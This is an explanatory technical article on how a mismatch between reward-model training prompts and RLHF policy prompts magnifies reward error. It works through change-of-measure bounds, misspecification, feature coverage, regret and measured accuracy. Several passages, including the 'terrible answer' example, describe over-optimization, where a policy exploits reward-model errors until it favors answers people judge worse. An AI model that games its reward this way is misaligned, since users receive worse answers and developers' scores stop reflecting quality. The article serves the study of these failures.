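# Reward Model Coverage of the Prompts Used in Policy Optimization

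## The two prompt sets in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it mostly where no simple rule separates good answers from bad ones, as with advice, essays or everyday conversation. People cannot grade every answer the policy writes during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores the policy's answers, most of which no person reads.

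Reward model training and policy optimization both start from prompts, the requests a user might type. In the first stage, annotators compare answers to a set of prompts, and the reward model learns from their choices. In the second, the policy answers a set of prompts and the reward model scores its answers. The two sets may be identical, overlap, or have little in common. Where they differ, the policy learns from scores on kinds of prompts that no annotator judged, and it picks up any errors in those scores.

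### From preferences to a policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the pipeline to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and much later work has followed the form they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written by hand. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each prompt in a further set, and contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons from a single prompt.

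The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

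$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho_{\text{label}},\,(y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the distribution of labelled prompts, those for which someone collected preferences. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss does not make scores comparable across prompts. For each prompt, the reward model has to get the order and spacing of the possible answers right.

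Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer draws a prompt from a distribution $\rho$, the RL prompts. The policy $\pi$ writes an answer, the reward model returns a single number, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

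The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising but people no longer judge the answers to be improving.

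This objective contains no human labels, so any text can serve as an RL prompt. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) therefore uses separate data sets in the two formulas, one for reward training and one for policy training.

### Prompt shift, response shift and labelling-rule shift

A reward model's input is a prompt together with an answer, so a comparison of the two stages has to track both. The notation here follows Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, with one change: $\pi_{\text{data}}$ stands for whatever wrote the answers in the preference data, often a mixture of several models. The reward-training distribution and the RL distribution are then

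$$D_{\text{train}}(x,y) = \rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x), \qquad D_{\text{RL}}(x,y) = \rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

Dividing one by the other splits the mismatch into a factor for prompts and a factor for answers:

$$\frac{D_{\text{RL}}(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)} = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Tang and colleagues use this split to give prompts and answers separate coverage coefficients in their bound on reward error.

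Prompt shift occurs when the first factor, the density ratio, differs from 1. Suppose that 90% of the labelled prompts are casual conversation and 10% ask for code, while the RL prompts are split evenly between the two. The density ratio is then 5 for coding prompts and about 0.56 for conversational ones. Half the prompts in RL are of a type that made up only a tenth of the reward model's labelled prompts. If the labelled set contained no code, the ratio for coding prompts would be infinite.

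Response shift is a change in the second factor. Suppose both stages use the same requests for summaries and the labelled answers are plain paragraphs, but after several thousand updates the policy writes long bulleted lists. The prompts have not changed, but the reward model now scores a kind of answer that its annotators rarely compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization to the policy moving steadily away from the fine-tuned model's answers, on which the reward model was trained.

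Developers fix the prompt shift before the first policy update, when they choose the prompts. Response shift usually grows as the policy changes, although some is present from the start if other models wrote the answers in the preference data. The KL penalty applies only to the answers, so even if the policy never moved from the reference model and the penalty stayed at zero, the reward model could still misjudge answers to unfamiliar prompts. New kinds of prompts normally lead to new kinds of answers, as when a request for code produces code. The factorization counts this change in answers as prompt shift because its second factor compares answers to the *same* prompt.

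Both are cases of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that links inputs to correct labels does not. In a labelling-rule shift, the rule itself changes, as it did for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For a dangerous request, a detailed answer could therefore beat a cautious one under the training instructions and lose to it under the evaluation instructions, even though the prompt and both answers were the same. The change appears in neither factor in the equation, and reweighting the old comparisons cannot correct for it.

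A change of annotators can have a similar but weaker effect. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four groups of contractors and tested them on labels from a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels had been in the training data. These shifts can also happen together. A developer who adds safety prompts may well write new safety guidelines for the annotators, and a fall in measured accuracy then has more than one possible cause.

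A developer can match the two prompt sets by reusing the prompts that annotators labelled or by drawing new prompts from the same source. New prompts from the same source involve no prompt shift, since the density ratio is 1 everywhere, even though the reward model was not trained on them. Its errors on these prompts are ordinary generalization error, which a held-out test set can estimate. Reused prompts are not new to the reward model, but it may have partly memorized their comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Accuracy on reused prompts can therefore overstate how good a reward model is, and it is a poor guide to accuracy on new answers from a changing policy.

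Defining "the same source" also requires care, because one person's requests tend to resemble one another. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so the validation and test prompts came from customers who were absent from the training data. This is a harder test than a random split, but it still covers only one product's users.

### How developers have assembled the two sets

InstructGPT's reward model trained on 33,207 prompts, of which contractors wrote 6,623 and customers of OpenAI's programming interface submitted 26,584. The RL stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers. If the customer prompts in both sets came from the same stream, their density ratio was about 1.25, and that of contractor-written prompts was zero. This mismatch is mild because the policy trained only on a kind of prompt that had labels, even though some of the labelling effort went to prompts it never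 trained on. Ouyang and colleagues report a similar mix of uses in the two sets, and the median prompt lengths were 64 and 62 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Ivison and colleagues report that later work typically took its RL prompts either from the reward-training data or from a generic pool of queries that developers expected users to send. They also tried a different approach, adding 20,000 mathematical and 20,000 coding prompts without preference labels to those in UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-labelled preferences, and then sampling the mixture down to the original size of 60,908 prompts.

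The Allen Institute for AI's open recipe, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), differs greatly from this pattern. Lambert and colleagues assembled 271,409 preference pairs for their 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the prompts came from supervised fine-tuning and others were new. For most of the data, several models wrote answers and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The final recipe then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the labelled pairs themselves and so needs neither a separate reward model nor a second set of prompts. Lambert and colleagues did train a reward model to compare DPO with PPO, and they kept the prompts the same to make the comparison fair.

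Their last stage used a different prompt set, which contained 29,946 school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. A program decided whether each answer was correct, so no reward model had to score the answers. A trained reward model served only as the starting point for PPO's value model, which estimates how much reward to expect.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, describes a more recent open recipe that keeps a reward model and trains it on the same prompts later used for RLHF. The reward model is generative, meaning it writes out its reasoning about two answers before scoring them. It gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. Its training data combined HelpSteer3, a collection of preference judgements, with part of a public set of human votes from the comparison site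 LMArena and a synthetic blend of safety data. It was trained with a penalty for the distance between predicted and recorded scores instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. The question of coverage still applies, because the recorded scores belong to a particular set of prompts.

Developers have several reasons not to keep the two prompt sets identical. The most obvious is that labelled prompts are more expensive, since each needs at least two answers and a judgement between them, whereas an RL prompt needs only its own text. Developers also want the policy to improve at things the annotators never covered, and adding prompts is the quickest way to try. Ivison and colleagues tried this with mathematical and coding prompts.

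*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the RLHF data set of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) again draws on HelpSteer3 and the LMArena votes, with some newer human preferences added. Reusing a public collection means accepting its choice of prompts, and licences narrow that choice further. Both LMArena selections were limited to commercially usable portions, and Lambert and colleagues left out HelpSteer2 because some of its prompts came from conversations of doubtful legal status. Finished reward models are also reused. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues used the public model Skywork-Reward-V2 to score competition mathematics, questions gathered from the web and open-ended chat. In such cases, the people who chose the RL prompts may have had no contact with those who chose the labelled prompts.

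User behaviour also changes. Ouyang and colleagues had to ask contractors to write the earliest prompts because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Once a model that followed instructions was available, customers sent many of them. Labels collected before a model's abilities change can therefore miss requests that people make only afterwards.

### Where trained reward models remain in use

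Reward models no longer score the responses to every prompt. Yin and colleagues say RLHF is now used mainly for open-ended conversation, while rule-based checkers reward answers in mathematics and other fields where a reference answer exists. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) likewise uses a separate verifier for each checkable task and a generative reward model for the rest. The reward model compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer, and it is still trained on curated preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss like the Bradley–Terry loss above.

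Language-model judges, which are general-purpose models that grade answers according to written instructions, fall between checkers and trained reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used unit tests for competitive programming and inspected database states for tool use, but used judges for subtle multi-turn instructions and for questions about long documents. These judges have no preference set collected for the task, and so no labelled prompts in the sense used here. They can still be wrong on unfamiliar material, but one cannot estimate that risk by comparing two prompt sets.

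How much a trained reward model adds depends on the task. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on fixed sets of prompts, changing only the source of reward. With 5,000 competition problems, a rule-based checker raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 71.6% to 79.8%, and the reward model raised it to 78.8%. With 5,000 web questions, mostly scientific, the reward model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, to 47.8%, compared with 35.1% for a verifier that compared final answers. The similar mathematics results are weak evidence that reward models extrapolate to new subjects, because the Skywork preference data used to train the reward model may have included mathematics. The gap on open-ended answers is better evidence that checkers have not made reward models redundant.

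*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward models that return only a score outperformed generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, though the generative models gained more from greater size. Trained reward models can also be used before a separate final stage. The developers of *Nemotron 3 Super* used theirs throughout reinforcement learning across many task environments, and again in a final stage of RLHF alone.

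This division of labour changes which prompt shifts matter. If a developer adds competition mathematics to the RL prompts and scores it with a checker, the reward model has nothing new to score. The risk comes from open-ended requests on subjects the annotators never saw, where there is no reference answer to reveal a bad score.

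## How a prompt mismatch enlarges reward error in theory

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the labelled prompts, but the policy depends on the reward model's accuracy on the RL prompts, which may have no comparisons. The theory of covariate shift relates the two by giving an upper limit on the error in the RL stage, and it identifies conditions under which no finite limit exists.

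### The change-of-measure bound

Suppose that a true reward $r^\star(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, expresses how good people would find each answer, and that the reward model's scores lie on the same scale. The error on one answer is $e(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - r^\star(x,y)$. Tang and colleagues take a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and write down the RL objective twice, once with the reward model's scores ($J_\phi$) and once with the true reward ($J_\star$). Both versions contain the same KL penalty, which cancels in the subtraction:

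$$J_\phi(\pi_\theta) - J_\star(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{RL}}}[e(x,y)].$$

The right-hand side is the average error on the policy's own answers to the RL prompts. No one has labelled those answers, so the proof rewrites the average in terms of the reward-training distribution. Let $w(x,y) = D_{\text{RL}}(x,y)/D_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ be the combined ratio for prompts and answers. Then

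$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{RL}}}[e] = \sum_{x,y} D_{\text{RL}}(x,y)\,e(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} D_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,w(x,y)\,e(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e].$$

Statisticians call this step a change of measure, because an average over one distribution has become a weighted average over another. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger in size than the product of the two root-mean-square values:

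$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]} \;=\; C(\theta)\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and $C(\theta)$ is the factor by which the mismatch can magnify it. The ratio $w$ averages to 1 over the training distribution, so $C(\theta)^2$ equals 1 plus the variance of $w$. If the two distributions match, the variance is zero and $C(\theta) = 1$.

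The last step separates prompts from answers. The ratio $w$ is the density ratio for prompts multiplied by a ratio for answers. Replacing the answer part with its largest value over all prompts gives

$$C(\theta) \le C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{pol}}(\theta), \qquad C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_{x} \frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}},$$

$$C_{\text{pol}}(\theta) = \sup_x \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

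The prompt coverage coefficient, $C_{\text{prompt}}$, is the root-mean-square density ratio over the labelled prompts. It stays the same throughout RL if the prompts do. $C_{\text{pol}}$ measures response shift and can become very large, because it takes its value from the single worst prompt and the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the average squared ratio were only 1.01 at each token, $C_{\text{pol}}$ would be about 12 for a 500-token answer.

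The bound requires the labelled data to put some probability wherever the RL stage does, and both the average squared ratio and $L_{\text{train}}$ must be finite. The same true reward must also apply in both stages, which rules out a labelling-rule shift. Developers cannot compute the right-hand side from preference data alone, because $L_{\text{train}}$ compares scores with $r^\star$ and annotators report only which of two answers they prefer. Tang and colleagues report no experiments, so their work does not show how close real reward models come to the bound.

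The full theorem adds two terms to this one. The first accounts for sampling a finite number of prompts and answers, and the second for the common practice of capping extreme values in the KL estimate. Drawing more RL prompts shrinks the sampling term but does not change the reward error term, $C(\theta)\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$.

### A three-category example

Suppose a developer's prompts fall into three categories, and within each category the prompts and answers have the same distribution in both stages. Then $C_{\text{pol}}$ is 1, and only the proportions of the categories change. $C_{\text{prompt}}^2$ is the sum, over the three categories, of each category's squared RL share divided by its labelled share.

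| Category | Labelled share | RL share | Density ratio | Contribution to $C_{\text{prompt}}^2$ | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Code | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 40% | 8 | 3.20 | 0.20 |

The contributions add up to 3.69, so $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1.92. Mathematics accounts for 87% of the total. The reward model's overall root-mean-square error is

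$$\sqrt{0.70(0.08)^2 + 0.25(0.10)^2 + 0.05(0.20)^2} \approx 0.095$$

on the labelled prompts. With the RL shares in place of the labelled ones, it is 0.145. The reward model is the same in both calculations, but its weakest category now has eight times the weight.

The bound is $1.92 \times 0.095 \approx 0.182$. It limits the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other. With the errors in the table, the average could reach only 0.134, and only if all scores erred in the same direction, and by the same amount within each category. The bound is looser because it uses the overall error of 0.095 and ignores how that error is spread across categories. A reward model with errors of about 0.02 on chat, 0.06 on code and 0.39 on mathematics would also have an overall error of 0.095 on the labelled prompts, but its average error in RL could reach 0.182. Cauchy–Schwarz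 is exact when errors are proportional to the density ratio, so the worst case is a reward model whose errors are largest where labels are scarcest relative to RL use.

The largest density ratio limits the root-mean-square error in RL, here to $\sqrt{8} \times 0.095 \approx 0.268$, compared with the actual 0.145. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ does not limit this error, because positive and negative errors cannot cancel in a root-mean-square.

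The labelled error can also mislead when the labelled set changes. If the reward model stayed the same but mathematics made up 10% of the labelled prompts and chat 65%, the labelled error would rise from 0.095 to 0.103 because the test would contain more hard prompts. But $C_{\text{prompt}}$ would fall to 1.45 and the bound to 0.150. A developer who looked only at held-out error would think the situation had got worse.

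Suppose instead that the developer cuts the mathematical share and gives the difference to chat. At 1% mathematics, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 4.06 and the bound is 0.355. At 0.1% the bound is 1.08, which is uninformative because an error on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. With no mathematical labels, the density ratio requires division by zero, and the change of measure fails because no weighting of the labelled data can reproduce a category that is absent from it. The labels still constrain the error on 60% of the RL prompts, but not on the other 40%. The error there could be small if the reward model extrapolates well from chat and code, but the density ratio does not measure this.

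Using only three categories can also understate the mismatch, because grouping prompts averages out the differences within each group. If the labelled mathematics prompts are all school algebra and half of the RL mathematics prompts require proofs, the true coefficient is infinite, but the table stays the same. The 1.92 is therefore a lower bound, and a finer estimate requires estimating the density ratio from samples of both prompt sets.

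### The constant that preferences do not determine

The Bradley–Terry loss is unchanged if the reward model adds a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that the best policy is unchanged as well. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has the form

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

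Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator and every term of $Z(x)$ by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, so the two factors cancel.

The average error in the bound therefore does not reliably predict the effect on the policy. If the reward model scores every answer to a mathematical prompt 0.3 too high and is otherwise perfect, its average error in RL is 0.12 in the three-category example, yet the optimal policy is the same as under the true reward. If instead a prompt has two equally likely answers worth 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward model swaps their scores, the errors of −0.6 and +0.6 average to zero, but training favors the worse answer.

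A small change to the bound deals with the constant. For each prompt, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_y[e(x,y)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}_y[e(x,y)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_y\big(e(x,y)\big).$$

The first part contains the constant, which raises or lowers the objective by the same amount for every policy. The second measures how unevenly the reward model errs across answers to the same prompt, and only this part affects comparisons between policies. When comparing two policies, one can therefore subtract each prompt's mean error and use the second part in place of $L_{\text{train}}$. The errors in the table are best read as those that remain after this subtraction.

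These results describe the exact optimum. During training, large differences in $c(x)$ between prompts can add noise to the policy's updates if the algorithm does not subtract a suitable baseline for each prompt.

### Why more labels may not remove the error

$C_{\text{prompt}}$ multiplies $L_{\text{train}}$, so a finite mismatch would do no lasting harm if enough labels could drive the training error to zero. This is possible only if the reward model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent people's preferences exactly. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that for a correctly specified model, maximum likelihood without weighting the examples is optimal under covariate shift as the number of examples grows.

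A short argument explains the result. The slides for *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) give it for models in general. For one prompt and two answers, let $p^\star$ be the probability that people prefer the first answer. If the reward model assigns this preference a probability of $p$, its expected loss is the KL divergence between $p^\star$ and $p$, plus a fixed amount that depends only on $p^\star$. The divergence is zero when $p = p^\star$ and positive otherwise, so the true parameters give the lowest possible loss on every prompt. Changing how common each prompt is doesn't affect this.

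This argument assumes that the labelled data are enough to identify the true parameters. A large neural network may be able to represent the true reward, but it can also represent many functions that match the true reward on chat and code and differ on mathematics. If mathematics has no labels, even unlimited chat labels may not be enough to distinguish these functions.

A misspecified reward model cannot fit every type of prompt exactly, so its estimates depend on the mix of prompts in the labelled data. Suppose that on the Bradley–Terry scale the longer of two answers is truly one point better for chat and code and one point worse for mathematics, but the reward model has a single length parameter for all prompts. If 95% of the labelled prompts are chat and code and 5% are mathematics, people choose the longer answer 70.8% of the time, and with unlimited data the parameter converges to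 0.89. In the RL mix of 60% and 40%, people choose the longer answer 54.6% of the time, and the best value is 0.19. Collecting more labels in the old proportions would still bring the estimate closer to 0.89 instead of 0.19.

Weighting the data to match the RL prompts would recover 0.19, which is the usual reason for importance weighting. But the reward model would still prefer longer answers to mathematical prompts. Weighting gives the best compromise for a model with one length parameter, and only a more flexible model could get both kinds of prompt right. With limited data, full weighting may not be the best choice. Shimodaira found that the best weights for moderate sample sizes lie between no weighting and full weighting, and proposed choosing them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

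Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much error the compromise can cause. They studied squared-error regression, a simpler problem than learning from preferences. They assumed that some available predictor is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on every input, and let $C_\infty$ be the largest density ratio. Even with infinite data, ordinary training can then produce a mean squared error of almost $C_\infty\varepsilon^2$ on the new distribution, compared with at most $\varepsilon^2$ for that available predictor.

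Their construction also applies to the three categories. Suppose one predictor is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, and a second is perfect on chat and code but wrong by just under 0.447 on mathematics. On the labelled prompts, the first has a mean squared error of 0.01, and the second has very slightly less, since $0.05 \times 0.447^2 \approx 0.01$. Training therefore selects the second. On the RL prompts, where mathematics has a 40% share, the second predictor's mean squared error is about 0.08, eight times the first's. A held-out test on labelled prompts would not reveal this larger error.

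Amortila and colleagues distinguish misspecification error from the error caused by having too few examples. A density ratio of 8 can also make a labelled set only as informative as one an eighth of its size, but that error shrinks as labels are added, while the misspecification error remains.

In practice, a reward model is unlikely to be able to represent the human reward exactly, because it has limited capacity and has to fit the pooled choices of people who disagree. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the human reward generally lies outside the set of functions the reward model can represent, and explains over-optimization as covariate shift under this misspecification. Its analysis uses the same prompt distribution for reward model training and policy optimization, so only the answers shift, but the reasoning applies equally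 to a shift in prompts.

### Covering features instead of prompts

Developers usually build reward models on a pretrained language model, which already represents related requests in similar ways, so a label for one prompt can improve the scores for another. The density ratio treats every prompt as unrelated to the others, so a bound based on it can be far too pessimistic.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a reward model in which this sharing is explicit. The reward is linear, $r(x,y) = b^\top f(x,y)$, where $f(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and $b$ contains the weights that the reward model has to learn. In a language model, the features would typically be the output of the pretrained network without its last layer. A comparison between two answers depends only on the difference between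 their features, $z = f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_0)$. The matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$$

records how much the $n$ labelled comparisons varied in each direction. For a new pair of answers with feature difference $z$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|z^\top(\hat b - b)\big| \le \sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\hat b - b)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat b - b)}.$$

The left-hand side is the error in the predicted score gap. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the second factor on the right is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so it shrinks as the number of labels grows. The first factor replaces the density ratio and is large when the new pair differs in a direction in which the labelled pairs rarely differed.

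Suppose there are two features, correctness and clarity, and the labelled prompts are all chat or code. In half of the comparisons the answers differ by one unit in correctness, and in the other half by one unit in clarity. Two answers to a new mathematical prompt differ by one unit in correctness. The density ratio for mathematics is infinite, but the first factor is only $\sqrt{1/0.5} \approx 1.4$, because the reward model learned how much correctness matters from the chat and code prompts, and under the linear assumption it matters equally in mathematics.

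Feature coverage can also be poor when the prompts match perfectly. If only 2% of the labelled pairs differ in correctness, the factor rises to about 7.1, and the developer needs 25 times as many labels to restore the earlier error limit. If no pairs differ in correctness, no number of labels can restore it. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ could equal 1 in both cases, because it does not depend on which answers the annotators compared.

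Zhu and colleagues then bounded the loss from using the learned reward to choose answers. Their method is pessimistic, meaning it lowers a policy's estimated value when the data leave that value uncertain. The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the estimation error multiplied by a coverage factor for the best policy's average features. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so no method can avoid this dependence in general. They draw the labelled prompts and the test prompts from one distribution, but the labelled data enter the upper bound only through $\Sigma$ and $n$, so the argument extends to labelled prompts from elsewhere if the same linear reward holds for both sets of prompts.

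The undetermined constant appears again here in another form. In one of their examples, a prompt has two answers with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature is the same in both, so comparing them reveals nothing about its weight, and a naive coverage measure goes to infinity. Subtracting a reference vector, such as the features of the second answer, removes the shared part without changing the ranking of the answers, and the coverage factor is then at most 1.

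The optimistic result for mathematics depends on adequate features. If judging a proof requires noticing gaps in the argument and the features do not represent them, the linear model is misspecified and the guarantee no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues also keep the features fixed, but they note that InstructGPT's developers trained the whole network, as developers generally do. In that case, training on chat and code may change the features that mathematical scores depend on. How far a reward model can extrapolate therefore has to be tested empirically.

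### When low average error still permits a bad policy

Developers ultimately care about regret, which is how much worse the trained policy does on the true objective than the best policy would. For small errors the connection is simple. Let $\pi^\star$ be the optimal policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the optimal policy for the reward model. From the closed form that Rafailov and colleagues use, it follows that

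$$J_\star(\pi^\star) - J_\star(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)\big] \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\big(e(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The approximation holds when errors are small compared with $\beta$. Constants drop out because they do not affect a variance. If the errors in the three-category example are defined this way, regret is proportional to their mean square. It is then 2.3 times as large with the RL shares as with the labelled shares, for any $\beta$.

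The approximation breaks down when errors are large or the KL penalty is weak. Suppose a prompt has one terrible answer, worth 0, which the reference model generates once in a thousand attempts. All other answers are worth 0.5. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the terrible one a 1. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is only 0.032. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the terrible answer by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$. It generates that answer 1.2% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$, 13% at $\beta = 0.1$, and 96% at $\beta = 0.05$.

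In principle, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. If every prompt–answer pair has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in the labelled data, a mean squared error below $p_{\min}\delta^2$ means that no error exceeds $\delta$, so regret is at most $2\delta$. But a prompt has so many possible answers that $p_{\min}$ is vanishingly small for a language model, and no realistic reward model could reach the required error. At any average error a developer can reach, the reward model could still be completely wrong about some sufficiently rare set of pairs.

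Prompt shift exposes such mistakes even before the policy changes. If the developer adds more prompts to the RL set of a type that was rare among the labelled prompts, the reward model's errors on them affect the policy from its first update. Rare answers, by contrast, become common only if optimization favours them, and the KL penalty discourages that.

Scarce labels can lead to a poor policy even when the reward model is correctly specified. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size $n > 1$. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Picking the highest estimate favours answers whose rewards are overestimated, and poorly covered answers have the least reliable estimates.

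These arguments describe the best policy for a given reward model, and real training may stop well short of it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied the course of policy-gradient training and found that some errors do little harm. If the wrongly scored answers are improbable enough at the start, they barely influence the updates, and the policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced. The terrible answer above might never become common in a short training run. However, the starting probability that their theorem allows falls exponentially with training time, so this protection weakens quickly. Scoring an answer too low is also usually harmless if it already scores below the policy's average, unless it is the best answer.

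They also proved that an error in the reward model can speed up improvement. When a mediocre answer is more probable than the best one, training on the true reward can leave the policy favoring the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score moves the policy away from it sooner. The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and no KL penalty, so they do not describe how errors on one category of prompts affect another.

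Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, which also matters for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at the first level can improve the true reward much more slowly than one at the second. The slower one gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the initial policy tends to write, so the policy has little to learn from. For prompts without labels, the density ratio is infinite however far apart the scores are, but the effect on training differs. A reward model that scores all answers to a mathematical prompt about equally wastes most of the training on it, while one that spreads its scores widely in the wrong order pushes the policy towards bad answers.

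## Measured reward accuracy on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers usually measure how well a reward model extrapolates by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the annotators' preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. In most of the experiments below, the labelled data contained no prompts of the tested kind, so bounds based on the density ratio put no limit on the error.

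An ideal test would change only the prompts. The same models would write the answers, the same people would label the pairs of answers by the same rule, and the two answers in a pair would be as hard to tell apart on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. No experiment here meets all of these conditions.

### Translated and scrambled prompts

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers separately. They used a public OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than those in use today. The test pairs came from OpenAI's dataset of human preferences between summaries, in which the prompt is the text to summarize. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the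 original human labels. The table gives averages over the three languages.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

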